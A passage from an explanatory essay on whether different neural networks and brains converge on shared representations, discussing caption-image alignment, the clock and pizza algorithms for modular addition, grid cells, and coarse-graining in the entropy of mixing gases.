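*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that scores also depend on the data used for the comparison. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the agreement may reflect spurious correlations. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because all 204 pairs of networks that You and colleagues tested scored significantly better with the original captions than with shuffled ones. But this test cannot rule out that both networks learned the same quirks of how people photograph and describe things. The evidence for a shared representation is therefore good for broad categories and weak for fine details.

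### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also use the same representation in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on clock arithmetic with 59 hours instead of 12. Most arranged the numbers on circles, but they used two different methods to add them.

The "clock" method adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 2 is at 60°.

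The "pizza" method finds the midpoint between the two numbers on a clock face. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint of 12 and 2 lies in the direction of 1. On the clock, both pairs add up to 2, and both midpoints lie on the line through 1 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on, much like finding a slice of pizza.

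This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 4 and 10, but the answers are 12 and 2. With 59 hours no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones still cause errors. The networks reduce these errors by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When the researchers removed all but one circle from a pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

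Small design changes determined which method a network learned. The clock method requires multiplication, which a standard transformer can do with attention. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it did not depend on the input, the network learned the pizza method. Some networks used several methods in parallel.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. Similarly, each neuron in the trained networks responds to a set of possible answers, and combining neurons from different circles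 picks out the right one. In both clock and pizza networks, the number of different circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of hours.

Whether the networks share an algorithm therefore depends on how much detail we include in our description of it. The abstract description is enough to predict roughly how many circles a network needs. Only the more detailed one predicts that a single pizza circle, unlike a single clock circle, will fail on opposite numbers. Similar networks can learn different ways to compute even a short, exact rule.

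### Networks and brains

Huh and colleagues suggest that brains and artificial networks also become similar because they face similar tasks and data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts from the hypothesis that networks should resemble brains more closely when they are larger, trained on more tasks, or trained on several kinds of data.

The best-known match between networks and brains involves grid cells, neurons in mammals that fire when the animal is at regularly spaced places, which form a triangular pattern across the floor. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a network to keep track of its position from its own movements, and some of its units developed similar patterns. Ben Sorscher and colleagues also obtained such patterns and proposed a theory of why they arise. These results seemed to be evidence that evolution and training had found the same parts.

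In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete found that networks often learned to track position without developing grid-like units. The networks had learned to reproduce an artificial signal based on place cells, which are neurons that each fire in a particular area, rather than simply to report their coordinates. Whether grid-like units appeared depended on how the researchers had designed this signal. Sorscher and colleagues replied that the patterns appeared in exactly the cases their theory predicted.

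Both sides could be right. A theory might correctly predict which signals produce grids, but if researchers chose a signal because it produced grids, the match would be weak evidence of convergence. Independent evidence that real place cells provide such a signal would make the match more convincing. The dispute shows that the need to track position is not enough to produce grid cells.

Comparisons across many designs are less likely to depend on one such choice. In 2025 Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner looked for dimensions of activity that recur across vision networks with different architectures and training tasks. These shared dimensions also best matched activity in human visual cortex. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions hardly lowered its similarity to the brain. This is good evidence for some shared representation of images. It does not show that networks and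 brains compute it in the same way, and the networks had learned from the kinds of photographs people take.

### One world, human data or similar methods

Learners might resemble one another because they face the same world, learn from data that people made, or have similar designs and training methods. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human abilities and favour designs that suit existing hardware, which could make AI systems more alike.

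Comparing vision and language networks cannot separate these explanations, because the pictures and captions come from one world, people produced both, and the networks have similar architectures. More informative experiments would change one of these factors while keeping the others the same. The table shows how similar the learners should be if a single factor were responsible.

| Comparison | One world | Human-made data | Similar methods |
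|---|---|---|---|
| Different designs learn from unattended sensors in the same places | High | Low | Low |
| One design learns from people's photographs, and a copy learns from unattended sensors in the same places | High | Low | High |
| Two copies of one design learn in simulated worlds with different structures | Low | Low | High |

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results, though all three factors probably contribute. The researchers would need to test every network on the same scenes, with several observations of each, and compare both broad categories and fine details.

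Some existing experiments test parts of this table. The two networks trained on different kinds of taxi ride had the same city and design, but only one learned an accurate map, so sharing a city and design was not enough for them to arrive at the same model. The clock and pizza networks had the same data, but small differences in design led to different algorithms.

### Does physics settle which summary is right?

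People who believe in convergence often cite examples from physics, such as temperature, which seems to be a summary of a gas that any capable learner would discover. Some critics reply that this summary depends partly on the observer, who has to decide which microscopic arrangements to count as the same. Physicists call this grouping coarse-graining.

Suppose a partition divides a box into equal halves, and each half holds a different gas, with the same number of molecules at the same temperature and pressure. The partition is then removed and the gases mix. An observer who can distinguish the gases will calculate that the entropy has risen by one bit per molecule, while an observer who cannot will calculate that it has not changed, because the box looks the same to them as before.

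Neither observer has made a mistake. The first could have extracted work from the mixing by using a membrane that lets only one of the gases through. The second has no such membrane, and so loses nothing by ignoring the difference between the gases. Once they agree on what to distinguish, they will calculate the same entropy, because the gas determines the answer.

The critics add that physics uses different theories at different scales that do not always fit together smoothly. A learner with data from every scale might therefore end up with a patchwork of models instead of one. They also argue that AI systems learn mostly from records that people made with their own instruments and for their own purposes, so agreement between these systems may reflect a human view of the world.

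Concepts are not arbitrary under this argument, because two learners that can distinguish the same gases and have the same uses for them will need the same distinction. Nayebi's corollary similarly requires agents to face the same bets. But if one learner cannot separate the gases, it can predict everything it will ever observe about the box with a model that contains only one gas.
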